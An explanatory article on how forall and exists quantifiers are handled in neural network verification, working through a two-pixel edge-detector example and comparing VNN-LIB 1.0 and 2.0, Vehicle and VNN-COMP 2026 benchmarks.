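# Universal and existential quantifiers in specification languages for neural network verification

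## Images, perturbations and the two quantifiers

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about what a trained neural network computes. A user gives a program called a verifier the network and a specification, which precisely states the property the network should have. The verifier then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. Much of the work concerns image classifiers and a property called robustness, which means that small changes to an image should not change the label the network gives it.

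Specifications of this kind use two quantifiers from logic. The universal quantifier, "for all", means that a condition holds for every value in a stated range. The existential quantifier, "there exists", means that the condition holds for at least one value in the range. Specification languages usually write them as forall and exists.

Robustness needs a quantifier because no list of test images can express it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) traces the subject to a paper by Christian Szegedy and co-authors, who found that changes too slight to see could alter the decisions of even very accurate classifiers. The altered images are not in any data set, but a universal quantifier over all images close to a given photograph covers them and infinitely many others.

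### From pictures to functions

In verification, an image is a vector, an ordered list of numbers with one entry per pixel. Vehicle is a specification language whose compiler turns properties into input for verifiers. Its tutorial chapter *Proving Neural Network Robustness* uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image is a 28 by 28 grid, so its vector has 784 numbers, which the tutorial scales to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns a score for each label, of which MNIST has ten. The label with the highest score is the prediction.

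*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights, a vector of biases and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the biases and applies the activation function to the result. A network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next. In a ReLU network, every activation function is either the identity or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images splits into regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the pixels.

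### A two-pixel edge detector

A network with 784 inputs is too large to follow by hand. The worked example from here on has two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one score:

```
s(x) = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1) - 0.5
```

The classifier outputs "edge" if s(x) is above 0 and "flat" otherwise. It is a ReLU network in Bollig's sense, with two layers. The first has two neurons, which compute the brightness difference in each direction and apply ReLU; the second adds their values, subtracts 0.5 and applies the identity. At most one ReLU term can be positive, so the score is the absolute difference between the pixels, minus 0.5. It ranges from -0.5, when the pixels are equal, to 0.5, when one is fully dark and the other fully bright.

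Classifiers with only two labels commonly use one score and a threshold. To have a score per label instead, we can give "flat" a constant 0 and "edge" the value s(x). The labels then tie when s(x) = 0, and Bollig's rule that the lowest-numbered label wins a tie reproduces the classifier exactly as long as "flat" comes first. This tie matters below, where it determines the result at one value of epsilon.

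### Local robustness, by hand

A perturbation is a change added to an image. Here it is a pair d = (d1, d2), and usually neither entry may exceed some number epsilon in absolute value. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel may change by the full epsilon at once. The permitted images fill a square around the original, or a 784-dimensional box for MNIST. Papers often write this condition as a bound on the "l-infinity norm" of d, which is the largest absolute value among its entries.

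Local robustness concerns one fixed image with a known label. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state it as a forall over all inputs within epsilon of that image: each of them must receive the target label. Take the image (0.9, 0.1). Its score is 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3, so the answer is "edge", and the property reads:

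```
forall d .
  |d1| <= epsilon and |d2| <= epsilon
  and both perturbed pixels lie in [0, 1]
    =>  s(0.9 + d1, 0.1 + d2) > 0
```

We can decide it by checking the perturbation that lowers the score most. The score falls as the two pixel values get closer, so this perturbation darkens the first pixel by epsilon and brightens the second by epsilon. The difference then shrinks from 0.8 to 0.8 - 2 epsilon, the smallest value any permitted perturbation can produce.

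With epsilon = 0.1, the worst case is the image (0.8, 0.2), which scores 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1. Every other permitted image scores at least 0.1, so this one calculation is enough to prove that all of the infinitely many permitted images score above 0, and the forall property holds.

With epsilon = 0.2, the same reasoning gives (0.7, 0.3), whose score is 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1, so the classifier outputs "flat". One such input, called a counterexample, is enough to refute a forall property.

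The worst score is 0.3 - 2 epsilon, as long as epsilon is at most 0.4 and the pixels cannot swap order. Robustness therefore holds for every epsilon below 0.15 and fails from 0.15 onwards. At 0.15 the worst image is (0.75, 0.25), which has a score of 0 and is classified as "flat" because ties count as "flat".

Random testing gives much weaker assurance, even on two pixels. At epsilon = 0.2, the valid perturbed images form a square with sides of length 0.3, and the classifier labels those in a small triangle in one corner "flat". The triangle covers one eighteenth of the area, so ten images drawn evenly at random from the square would all miss it about 56% of the time. At epsilon = 0.16, the triangle shrinks to roughly 0.3% of the area, but the property is still false. Adversarial attacks search for counterexamples much more cleverly than random sampling does, but Brix and colleagues point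 out that a failed attack does not show that the property holds either.

"Robust" also has more than one formal meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give a version that doesn't mention labels and instead requires the output to move by at most a small delta whenever the input moves by at most epsilon. In the edge detector, perturbing (0.9, 0.1) by up to 0.1 per pixel can move the score by as much as 0.2, so with delta = 0.1 this version fails even though the label cannot change. With epsilon = 0.2 and delta = 0.4, it holds even though the label can flip. This version and the label-based one are both forall properties over the same perturbations, so a reader who sees "verified robust" in a report needs to know which condition was verified.

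### "Not forall" is "exists not"

The refutation at epsilon = 0.2 used a fact that holds for any condition whatever. To deny that every perturbation keeps the label is to claim that some perturbation changes it:

```
not (forall d . P(d))   is equivalent to   exists d . not P(d)
```

In the edge detector, the forall property fails for exactly the same values of epsilon at which a permitted image with the answer "flat" exists, namely 0.15 and above. The image (0.75, 0.25) is permitted at those values and gets the answer "flat", while below 0.15 the worst score is still positive.

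Likewise, "not exists" is equivalent to "forall not". The image (1, 0) scores 0.5, which proves the exists property "some valid image scores at least 0.4". An input that proves an exists property is called a witness. No single image can refute the property "some valid image scores at least 0.6". Refuting it takes a forall statement, namely that every valid image scores at most 0.5. In general, one point can prove an exists property or refute a forall property, but refuting an exists property or proving a forall property requires an argument about the entire range of inputs.

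Each quantifier can be defined using the other and "not", so a logic needs only one of them. Gottlob Frege's 1879 notation had a sign for forall but none for exists. Bollig's specification logic has exists in its grammar and defines forall as "not exists not".

Verifiers rely on this economy. The question they answer is a satisfiability query: is there an input that meets all these constraints? The possible answers are sat, unsat and unknown. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give precisely this meaning to queries in VNN-LIB, a format that many verifiers share: given the networks, does some assignment of values to their inputs make every assertion true? There is an exists in that question and no forall. A user who wants a forall property checked has to ask for its opposite. For the edge detector at epsilon = 0.2, the opposite of robustness is this list of constraints:

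```
0.7 <= x1 <= 1
0   <= x2 <= 0.3
s(x) <= 0
```

The query keeps the bounds on the pixels and negates the conclusion, from "above 0" to "at most 0". It is sat, with (0.7, 0.3) as one solution, so robustness fails. At epsilon = 0.1, the bounds become 0.8 to 1 for x1 and 0 to 0.2 for x2. The pixels then differ by at least 0.6, but a score of 0 or less requires a difference of at most 0.5. No input meets all the constraints, so the query is unsat and robustness holds.

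### Prefix, block, alternation

Properties often have several quantifiers, and the ordered list of them in front of the condition is the quantifier prefix. Swapping adjacent quantifiers of the same kind doesn't change the meaning, so "for every d1 and every d2" is the same claim as "for every d2 and every d1". A run of adjacent quantifiers of one kind therefore counts as a single quantifier block. For example, robustness of an MNIST image quantifies over 784 pixel changes, but its prefix is one block of universal quantifiers.

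A change from forall to exists along the prefix, or from exists to forall, is an alternation, and here order matters a great deal. Set epsilon to 0.25 and consider two claims about the edge detector:

```
forall x . exists d .  the classifier answers "flat" on x + d
exists d . forall x .  the classifier answers "flat" on x + d
```

The first claim is true. Any image's two pixels differ by at most 1, and moving each up to 0.25 towards the other reduces the difference to 0.5 or less. The perturbation may depend on the image because the prefix introduces the image first. The second claim is false because it requires one perturbation that works for all images. The image (1, 0) becomes "flat" only under (-0.25, 0.25), and (0, 1) only under (0.25, -0.25).

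Negation can also obscure an alternation. "For every image, it is not the case that every perturbation keeps the label" uses only the quantifier "every", but by the equivalence above it means that for every image there exists a perturbation that changes the label. To count alternations, one therefore first moves each "not" inwards past the quantifiers and then reads off the prefix.

### Why not both?

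Tools for neural networks are far stricter than mathematicians about mixing the two quantifiers. Mathematicians do it routinely, as in the definition of a continuous function, which is a forall followed by an exists followed by another forall. An earlier edition of Vehicle's *Quantifiers* prohibited using both a forall and an exists over infinite domains in one property. Its example of a forbidden property was surjectivity, the claim that for every output y there exists an input x with f(x) = y. The current Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* narrows the restriction to properties with a quantifier of one kind inside the scope of the other, which still excludes surjectivity.

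For the edge detector, it is easy to prove that every score y between -0.5 and 0.5 has an image that produces it, for instance (y + 0.5, 0). But the standard route from a specification to a verifier does not support this kind of claim. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024), which describes a compiler for Vehicle, attributes the restriction to current solvers and VNN-LIB, which support only satisfiability queries.

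Security supplies more pressing cases than surjectivity. Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that the usual robustness notions have a fixed network and a single kind of quantifier, whereas the search for a backdoor does not. A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants through the training data, and a trigger is the input pattern that activates it. A network has a backdoor if there exists a trigger that works for all the images in question, which is the second, harder order in the pair of claims above. A verifier can handle either quantifier alone, which raises the question of why it cannot simply handle one inside the other.

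## Choosing what each quantifier ranges over

The sentence "no small perturbation changes the label of any image" doesn't specify which images or which perturbations it covers. The person writing the specification has to choose both, as well as the order of the quantifiers, before running any tool. Even in the edge detector, these choices can turn a true property into a false one.

### Which images

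In its narrowest reading, "all images" means every entry in a dataset. This quantifier is finite, so a tool can write the property out once per entry. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), which describes a specification platform built on the program-verification tool Why3, gives an example whose outer forall ranges over the rows of a data file. For each row, an inner forall ranges over the infinitely many perturbations that change each value by at most 0.01.

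A proof of this kind covers only the listed images and their close neighbours, and the lists tend to be short. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks with 100 random test images for each of two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, and three images for each of three traffic-sign networks. Some lists are also not fair samples. For a benchmark on CIFAR-10, a similar collection, the proposers discarded every image on which an attack succeeded and every image that a simple method could verify, then randomly chose 100 of the remaining images for each network. The share of these images that a verifier proves robust measures the verifier's performance, not how often the network is robust on ordinary photographs.

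The widest range is the whole pixel box, which contains every possible assignment of values between 0 and 1 to the pixels. A proof over the box is the strongest kind because it covers any image the network could later receive. A refutation is much less informative, since almost all of the box is noise. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether small MNIST classifiers were always confident when they reported a given digit, with no restriction on the input. The counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find one that looked close to the original dataset. Such counterexamples matter if an attacker can feed the network arbitrary pixels, but hardly at all if the input always comes from a scanner.

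Most users want something in between, the images that occur in use. Researchers call this set the data manifold, and Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. This is because a formula over pixels that picked out exactly the pictures containing a stop sign would itself be a stop-sign detector, and Xie and colleagues remark that machine learning would then be unnecessary.

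Specification writers therefore usually settle for the union of small regions around the images in a dataset. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that such regions around the MNIST training images covered 0% of the test images. Within each digit class, even the two closest images differ in some pixel by considerably more than 0.05, the largest bound in the 2021 competition. These distances are large partly because the l-infinity norm counts only the pixel that changes most, and shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel may turn some pixel from black to white. A proof over the union shows that the network's classifications of known images withstand slight noise, but it doesn't apply to new images outside those regions.

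Geng and colleagues propose to define the range by the network's own behaviour. They list the neurons that are active for at least 99% of a digit's training images, and those that are inactive for at least 99%, and quantify over all inputs that fit this pattern. For the digit 1, they proved that the network assigns the label 1 to every point in the pixel box that fits the pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 fit. Raising the threshold to 100% leaves fewer neurons in the pattern, so 1,124 test images fit, but they then ruled out only two of the nine other labels, even for inputs within 0.2 of a single image. The drawback is that the range depends on the network being verified, so retraining changes it, and an input that fits the pattern is not guaranteed to look like a 1 to a person.

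### Ranges built from other networks

A generator is a network that turns a few numbers into an image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained one for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two latent variables, extra numbers that account for variation such as how much of the centre line is visible. Feeding its output into the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. If G is the generator, z its inputs and P the condition on the controller, the change of range looks like this:

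```
forall x . (exists z . G(z) = x)  =>  P(x)
forall z . P(G(z))
```

The first line quantifies over the images that some z produces, and the second quantifies over z directly. They are equivalent because an exists in the premise of an implication becomes a forall when moved to the front, just as it would under a negation. A generator can therefore describe an intricate set of images without adding a quantifier alternation.

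Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches its centre for all images the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated views of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the proof doesn't extend to another airport. To check how well the generator covers even that stretch, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image it can produce. Asking whether every real image is close to the generator's output for some z requires a forall followed by an exists. The check was manageable because the forall ranged over a finite list of training images, leaving one search over z per image.

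Later work uses the same design. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a driving-scene generator with ten latent variables, again at 8 by 16 pixels. Ladner and colleagues list a generator benchmark with images up to 64 by 64 pixels.

A network can also test whether an image belongs to the range. Xie and colleagues designed NeSAL, an assertion language in which trained networks serve as predicates. A NeSAL property can require that whenever a separate network g detects a stop sign, the driving network f brakes. To restrict a property to realistic images, they make g an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. Autoencoders tend to rebuild familiar images well and strange ones badly, so the property applies only where the rebuilt image stays within some distance r of the original:

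```
forall x .  distance(x, g(x)) <= r  =>  P(x, f(x))
```

Cordeiro and colleagues list NeSAL as a language without an implementation, but Xie and colleagues built a prototype on the verifier Marabou. They ran 2,200 verification tasks, nearly all on images of at most 16 by 16 pixels. The counterexamples they show with the autoencoder look more like digits than noise.

The predicate is the weak point. A verifier searches the box for any x that passes the test and violates the condition, so it may return an image that g wrongly accepts, such as a counterexample to the stop-sign property that contains no stop sign. The proof also doesn't cover real stop signs that g fails to detect, because the property excludes them.

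Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a probability. They use a flow model, an invertible network F that turns points z into images, and design it to stretch volume by the same factor everywhere. A point that is likelier than another then becomes a likelier image, so the most typical share q of the learned distribution is exactly what F makes of a simple ball around the origin:

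```
forall z .  |z1| + ... + |zn| <= r(q)  =>  P(F(z))
```

The specification writer chooses q, the fraction of the learned distribution to check, and the verifier receives linear bounds on z. Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on images of digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with q set to 1%. A proof at that setting leaves the other 99% of the learned distribution unchecked. A larger q would cover more of it, but which inputs count as typical would still depend on the model's estimate.

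These guarantees all depend on how well the extra network matches reality. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which also puts generative models into specifications, acknowledges this and suggests that people inspect both the variation the model captures and the resulting counterexamples.

### Which perturbations

A bound of epsilon on every pixel is one choice of norm among several, and the value of epsilon means little without the norm. Under the per-pixel bound, the label of the earlier image (0.9, 0.1) is safe for every epsilon below 0.15. If epsilon limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of d1² + d2², the label is safe below about 0.212. If only one pixel may change, it is safe below 0.3. The competition benchmarks also vary how many pixels may change. For one network, Ladner and colleagues report perturbations that range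 from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

Mistakes of scale are easy to miss. The competition uses a bound of 1/255 for one set of CIFAR-10 images and bounds from 1 to 15 for traffic signs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 1 would allow every possible image, so the traffic-sign bounds are presumably measured in steps of 8-bit brightness. Similar mistakes can arise because, as Alberti and colleagues point out, many systems normalise an image just before it enters the network, in code that the verifier never receives. If that code stretches pixels from [0, 1] to [-1, 1], a bound of 0.2 at the network's input allows a change of only 0.1 in brightness.

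Specifications commonly add a validity condition, which requires every pixel of the perturbed image to stay in [0, 1]. The condition makes no difference for (0.9, 0.1), where the worst perturbation moves both pixels inwards. For the black image (0, 0), it doubles the bound the classifier can withstand. With the condition, neither pixel can drop below 0, so the difference between them is at most epsilon and the answer stays "flat" up to epsilon = 0.5. Without it, one pixel can rise while the other falls below 0, so the label can change once epsilon exceeds 0.25. An MNIST digit has hundreds of black background pixels that the condition restricts in the same way.

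The validity condition has to sit in a different place under each quantifier. Under a forall it is a premise: if d is within the bound and x + d is valid, the label stays the same. Under an exists, "and" must connect it to the conclusion. Someone who copies the implication across gets this:

```
exists d . (d within epsilon and x + d valid)  =>  the label changes
```

This is true of every classifier, because the perturbation (5, 5) makes the premise false and the implication therefore true. A forall can also make a property trivially true if its range is empty. Suppose the dataset stores brightness from 0 to 255 but the validity condition requires values in [0, 1]. A pixel at 200 then has no valid value within 0.1 of it, so the property holds whatever the network does.

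The writer must also decide whether pixel values are discrete or continuous. Image files usually store 256 brightness levels, so a quantifier over stored images ranges over a finite set. The edge detector has only 65,536 such images, and a program could try them all. For a CIFAR-10 image with a bound of 1/255, each of the 3,072 values can usually take three levels, which gives up to about 10^1465 combinations. That is too many to try, so verifiers generally treat pixels as continuous.

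A proof that a property holds for all real-valued inputs also covers the stored images among them, but a counterexample may not be a stored image. For example, suppose the edge detector's input has two pixels with brightness levels 230 and 25. The answer becomes "flat" once their difference is at most 127.5 levels. This requires changing each pixel by 38.75 levels if pixels can take real values, or by 39 if they must be whole levels. At a bound of 38.8 levels, robustness is therefore false for real-valued pixels but true for stored ones. If a property mixes the two quantifiers, neither answer carries over, because allowing real values makes the existential part easier to satisfy and the universal part harder. Wurm shows that, for backdoor triggers, allowing continuous values poses a different problem from using a fixed list of values.

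Networks run on floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding, while many verifiers work with real numbers. Roy and colleagues therefore have each VNN-LIB 2.0 query declare a number type, and they define a separate interpretation over the real numbers. Rounding matters most at ties. For the input (0.9, 0.1) with epsilon = 0.15, the only counterexample is the tie at (0.75, 0.25), on the edge of the permitted square. Since 0.9, 0.1 and 0.15 have no exact binary form, rounding can affect whether that point falls inside it.

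Earlier rounds of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this enlarged the quantifier's range, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be correct under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet its bounds exactly. If its output missed the constraints by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but could not invalidate another tool's proof.

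Pixel bounds are a poor way to describe some changes that matter in practice, such as the lighting and skid marks that Katz and colleagues mention. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute a set of images that covers a continuous range of camera positions in a modelled three-dimensional scene, so the quantifier can range over those positions. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) works along the local manifold of images instead of in a pixel box. Both approaches replace a bound that is easy to state with one that depends on a model of the scene or of the images.

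### Which order

A perturbation d fools the classifier on an image x if x and x + d get different labels. Each variable can be quantified universally or existentially, which gives four combinations. In this example, x ranges over the whole pixel box, and d changes each pixel by at most epsilon = 0.3.

| Property | Plain meaning | Perturbed pixels may leave [0, 1] | Perturbed pixels must stay in [0, 1] |
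| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| forall x . forall d . not fooled | The classifier is robust everywhere | false | false |
| exists x . exists d . fooled | It fails somewhere | true | true |
| forall x . exists d . fooled | Every image can be fooled | true | false |
| exists d . forall x . fooled | One perturbation fools all images | false | false |

The top two rows are negations of each other, so one example is enough to show which is true and which is false. The perturbation (-0.3, 0.3) turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.6, 0.4), which changes the answer from "edge" to "flat".

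The mixed properties need "fooled" as their condition. If the condition were "not fooled", every classifier would satisfy them, because d = (0, 0) is within any bound and never changes a label.

When pixels may leave [0, 1], every image has a perturbation that changes its class, because a perturbation can shift the difference x1 - x2 by up to 0.6 in either direction. An "edge" image has a difference between 0.5 and 1 in size, so a shift of 0.5 towards zero makes it "flat". A "flat" image has a difference of at most 0.5 in size, so a shift of 0.6 away from zero brings the size to at least 0.6 and makes the image "edge".

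With the pixel limit, the property is false, because valid perturbations of (0, 0) reach a difference of only 0.3, well short of an edge. Uniform grey images with brightness up to 0.2 or from 0.8 upwards also keep their label under every valid perturbation, while those in between can be perturbed to change theirs. Refuting the property took an argument about all the valid perturbations of one image, rather than just a single point.

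In the reverse order, the single d shifts the difference by t = d1 - d2. An image with difference -t/2 ends up with difference t/2, which has the same size, so its label doesn't change. For example, d = (-0.3, 0.3) turns (0.65, 0.35) into (0.35, 0.65), and both are "flat". Every d therefore fails on some image. The property still fails when pixels must stay in [0, 1], because the image (0.5 - d1/2, 0.5 - d2/2) has the required difference and stays in that range before and after the change.

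The answer can be different over a dataset. If the only images are (0.9, 0.1), (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), the perturbation (-0.3, 0.3) fools all three, so the exists-forall property is true. Adding the mirror image (0.1, 0.9) makes it false again, because a single perturbation would have to shift the difference down by at least 0.3 to fool (0.9, 0.1) and up by at least 0.3 to fool its mirror image.

Security researchers call a perturbation that works on many images a universal adversarial perturbation, and they seldom require it to work on every image. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) scores each perturbation by the probability that it changes the label of a random image, and rates a network by the highest score of any permitted perturbation. This replaces the inner forall with a proportion. It also offers a way around the lack of a definition of realistic images.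 *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) uses an earlier theorem that turns a result for k randomly selected images into a statistical estimate for the distribution they came from. The estimate applies in deployment only if the images there come from the same distribution.

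## Which quantifiers each specification language accepts

Verifiers take input in query languages, mainly VNN-LIB, in which a file lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The specification languages of Vehicle, CAISAR and the DNNV framework let people write "for every perturbation" directly and have a tool translate it.

One property is enough to show how the languages differ, that the edge detector outputs "edge" on every valid image within 0.1 per pixel of (0.9, 0.1). The earlier hand calculation proved this property.

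### VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 has no word for either quantifier. In the form that Roy and colleagues show, a file is a list of assertions about variables whose names begin with X for the network's inputs and with Y for its outputs:

```
; permitted images
(assert (and (<= 0.8 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 0.2)))
; the answer is "flat"
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

The verifier searches for values of X0 and X1 that make all the assertions true, so the file has an implicit exists in front of it. To check a forall property, the writer negates it by hand, and the property holds if the verifier returns unsat. The file does not record the original image, the value of epsilon, or that the last line is a negated conclusion.

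It is therefore easy to forget the negation and hard to notice the mistake. With `(> Y0 0.0)` as the last line, the verifier searches for a permitted image that the classifier still labels "edge". It finds one immediately and returns sat, which suggests that the classifier isn't robust. On a broken classifier that labels every image "flat", the same file gives unsat, which looks like a proof of robustness.

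Published accounts of the format can encourage this mistake. Alberti and colleagues formalize a VNN-LIB specification with a formula that starts with forall, whereas Roy and colleagues use one that starts with exists. The forall formula is the property the user wants to verify, and the exists formula is the query in the file, which negates that property. Ladner and colleagues confirm that each file in the competition defines a counterexample, so unsat means that the property holds.

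Under the same convention, an existential property is recorded as violated when it is true. One competition benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, so that a formula is satisfiable exactly when some input produces a particular output. Such an input exists for half of the formulas, and the competition records those instances as violated.

More labels make the negation longer. "The image is still a 7" means that label 7 scores higher than each of the nine other digits. Its negation is that at least one of the nine scores at least as high as label 7, which takes an "or" with nine parts. With "and" instead, the query is satisfied only by an image on which all nine score at least as high as label 7. Such images are much rarer, so an unsat result would be little evidence of robustness.

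Version 1.0 also assumes a single network with one input and one output. Roy and colleagues note that people worked around this by merging several networks into one file, so they verified a different file from the ones they deployed. A competition benchmark that reuses the taxiing controller of Katz and colleagues has another workaround. The benchmark's property compares the controller's output with a linear function of the inputs. Because of what they call a limitation of VNN-LIB, the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs into the network's output and a linear layer that does the calculation.

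Sources disagree on whether version 1.0 of the format allowed linear arithmetic constraints. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express them, while Roy and colleagues write that it had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each tool had its own parser, so support for these constraints probably depended on the tool.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. After a line with the version number, the robustness query looks like this:

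```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The declaration names the network and gives the types and sizes of its inputs and outputs. The network itself is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and the user passes both files to the verifier.

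This version has a formal grammar, which contains no quantifiers. An assertion is a comparison between arithmetic expressions, or a combination of comparisons using "and" and "or". The grammar also lacks "not" and implication, so the writer has to negate the individual comparisons instead, writing "not above 0" as "at most 0".

In Roy and colleagues' definition of a query, a single existential quantifier covers all the input tensors (arrays of numbers). A query has one tensor for each declared input, but only one quantifier block. The outputs need no quantifier because the networks compute them from the inputs. The same is true of hidden-layer values, which queries can also constrain in version 2.0.

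Only network declarations can introduce variables, so a query has network variables but no user variables. The writer therefore has to express the perturbation d as the difference between X and the original image. Surjectivity, the claim that every score y has an image that produces it, needs a variable for y, which the query lacks. Adding a second network that returns its input unchanged would supply one, but the same `exists` would bind it, so the query would test only whether some image produces some score.

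A query can declare several networks, or several copies of one network. An `equal-to` clause marks two declarations as referring to the same network, so one query can compare two images. Both images still belong to the single existential block.

The new version also allows multiplication of variables. If the verifier supports such arithmetic, a query can limit the Euclidean length of a perturbation by summing the squares of the pixel changes.

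A verifier doesn't have to support the whole language. Daggitt's announcement lists a set of logics and theories, each describing a subset that some verifiers may support. None of these subsets can have quantifiers, because the full language has none. The announcement also lists a standard command line that verifiers use to report what they can do. Roy and colleagues give the example of a tool that declares support only for queries over a single network, and so doesn't accept a query over several networks.

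The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports automatically by installing each registered verifier, running its `supports` command and storing the output. Users can then search by requirement, for instance for verifiers that handle a given class of arithmetic and convolutional layers. The search doesn't help someone whose property has alternating quantifiers, because the problem arises earlier, when they try to write the property as a query.

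### How the 2026 competition used version 2.0

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and used the version 1.0 file instead when they didn't recognize a construct. Results from the regular track therefore don't show which tools can read the new format.

Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track are a better test, since they existed only in version 2.0. Each has 50 instances, for a total of 200 of the competition's 3,618. Two of the four are about aircraft collision avoidance, and their names refer to monotonicity and to isomorphic networks, both of which involve more than one network or network copy. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the verifier α,β-CROWN scored 600 in this track, so it came first or tied for first on all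 six.

SobolBox accepted only version 1.0, and the parser of a new tool called Agate could not read strict inequalities. Agate's limitation affects the robustness query for a "flat" image, which uses the strict negation `(> Y[0] 0.0)`, but not the query for an "edge" image, which uses `(<= Y[0] 0.0)`.

The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 next year and adopt its standard command line. That will make it easier to run properties with several networks but won't add a second kind of quantifier.

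### Finite quantifiers, written out

A verifier can still handle a property with a forall followed by an exists if one of the two quantifiers ranges over a finite list. One competition benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in images. The network proposes five bounding boxes in each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in all. The property requires that, for every permitted perturbation of an image, at least one of these boxes still detects the object with enough confidence.

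The inner "exists" ranges over a finite list of boxes, so it is equivalent to an "or" with one part per box. Negating the property gives "there exists a perturbed image on which every box fails", where "every box fails" is an "and" over the same list. The only remaining quantifier is existential and ranges over images, as in a VNN-LIB query. VNN-LIB users have to write out the list, usually with a script, whereas Vehicle does it automatically.

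### Vehicle

In Vehicle both quantifiers are ordinary parts of the language. The robustness property can be written almost as it was on paper:

```
type Image = Tensor Real [2]

@network
score : Image -> Tensor Real [1]

@parameter
epsilon : Real

image : Image
image = [0.9, 0.1]

bounded : Image -> Bool
bounded d = forall i . -epsilon <= d ! i <= epsilon

valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

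@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall d .
  bounded d and valid (image + d) => score (image + d) ! 0 > 0
```

The exclamation mark selects an entry, so `d ! 0` is the change to the first pixel. Here d is a user variable, epsilon keeps its name, and the conclusion is not negated. The user supplies the network file and the value of epsilon when running the tool, so the same specification works for other classifiers and bounds.

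`forall` appears three times in this file, with two different uses. In `bounded` and `valid`, it ranges over the two pixel positions, and according to Vehicle's manual, such a quantifier is equivalent to a list of conditions joined by "and". In `robust`, it ranges over infinitely many perturbations, which only a verifier can check. The form `forall x in images` works like the quantifier over pixel positions, but ranges over the items in a list or dataset.

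The ban on nesting one kind of quantifier inside the other applies only to infinite ranges. Surjectivity, which it excludes, looks like this in Vehicle's current manual:

```
@property
bad1 : Bool
bad1 = forall y . exists x . f x == y
```

Moving the exists into a helper function doesn't help. Vehicle's older manual shows the attempt, with a function `hits` that contains the exists and a property that contains only a forall:

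```
hits y = exists x . f x == y
surjective = forall y . hits y
```

Replacing the exists with a negated forall fails too, because "not every x misses y" means "some x hits y". The current manual includes this example as well, but as printed it calls both quantified variables x and leaves y undefined. The intended property is presumably:

```
forall y . not (forall x . f x != y)
```

The compiler looks for alternation in the logic of a property, not in its wording, and reports where the alternation comes from.

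The older rule also forced users to split a property in two if the quantifiers merely stood side by side. The manual for version 0.26.1 of Vehicle permits that arrangement, so a user can now state in one property that no valid image scores above 0.5 and that some valid image scores at least 0.4:

```
(forall x . valid x => score x ! 0 <= 0.5) and
  (exists x . valid x and score x ! 0 >= 0.4)
```

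Vehicle can check each half separately and combine the answers.

Finite alternations pass as well, and Vehicle's tutorial contains one that is easy to overlook. It concerns ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score wins. The property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In outline:

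```
forall x . dangerous x =>
  not (forall j . j != clear => score x ! clear < score x ! j)
```

Moving the "not" inwards turns the inner forall into an exists, so the property becomes "for every dangerous situation, there exists an advisory that scores no higher than 'clear of conflict'". The exists comes after a forall, but the advisory index j takes only five values. Vehicle turned the property into a single query, and the verifier Marabou found a counterexample.

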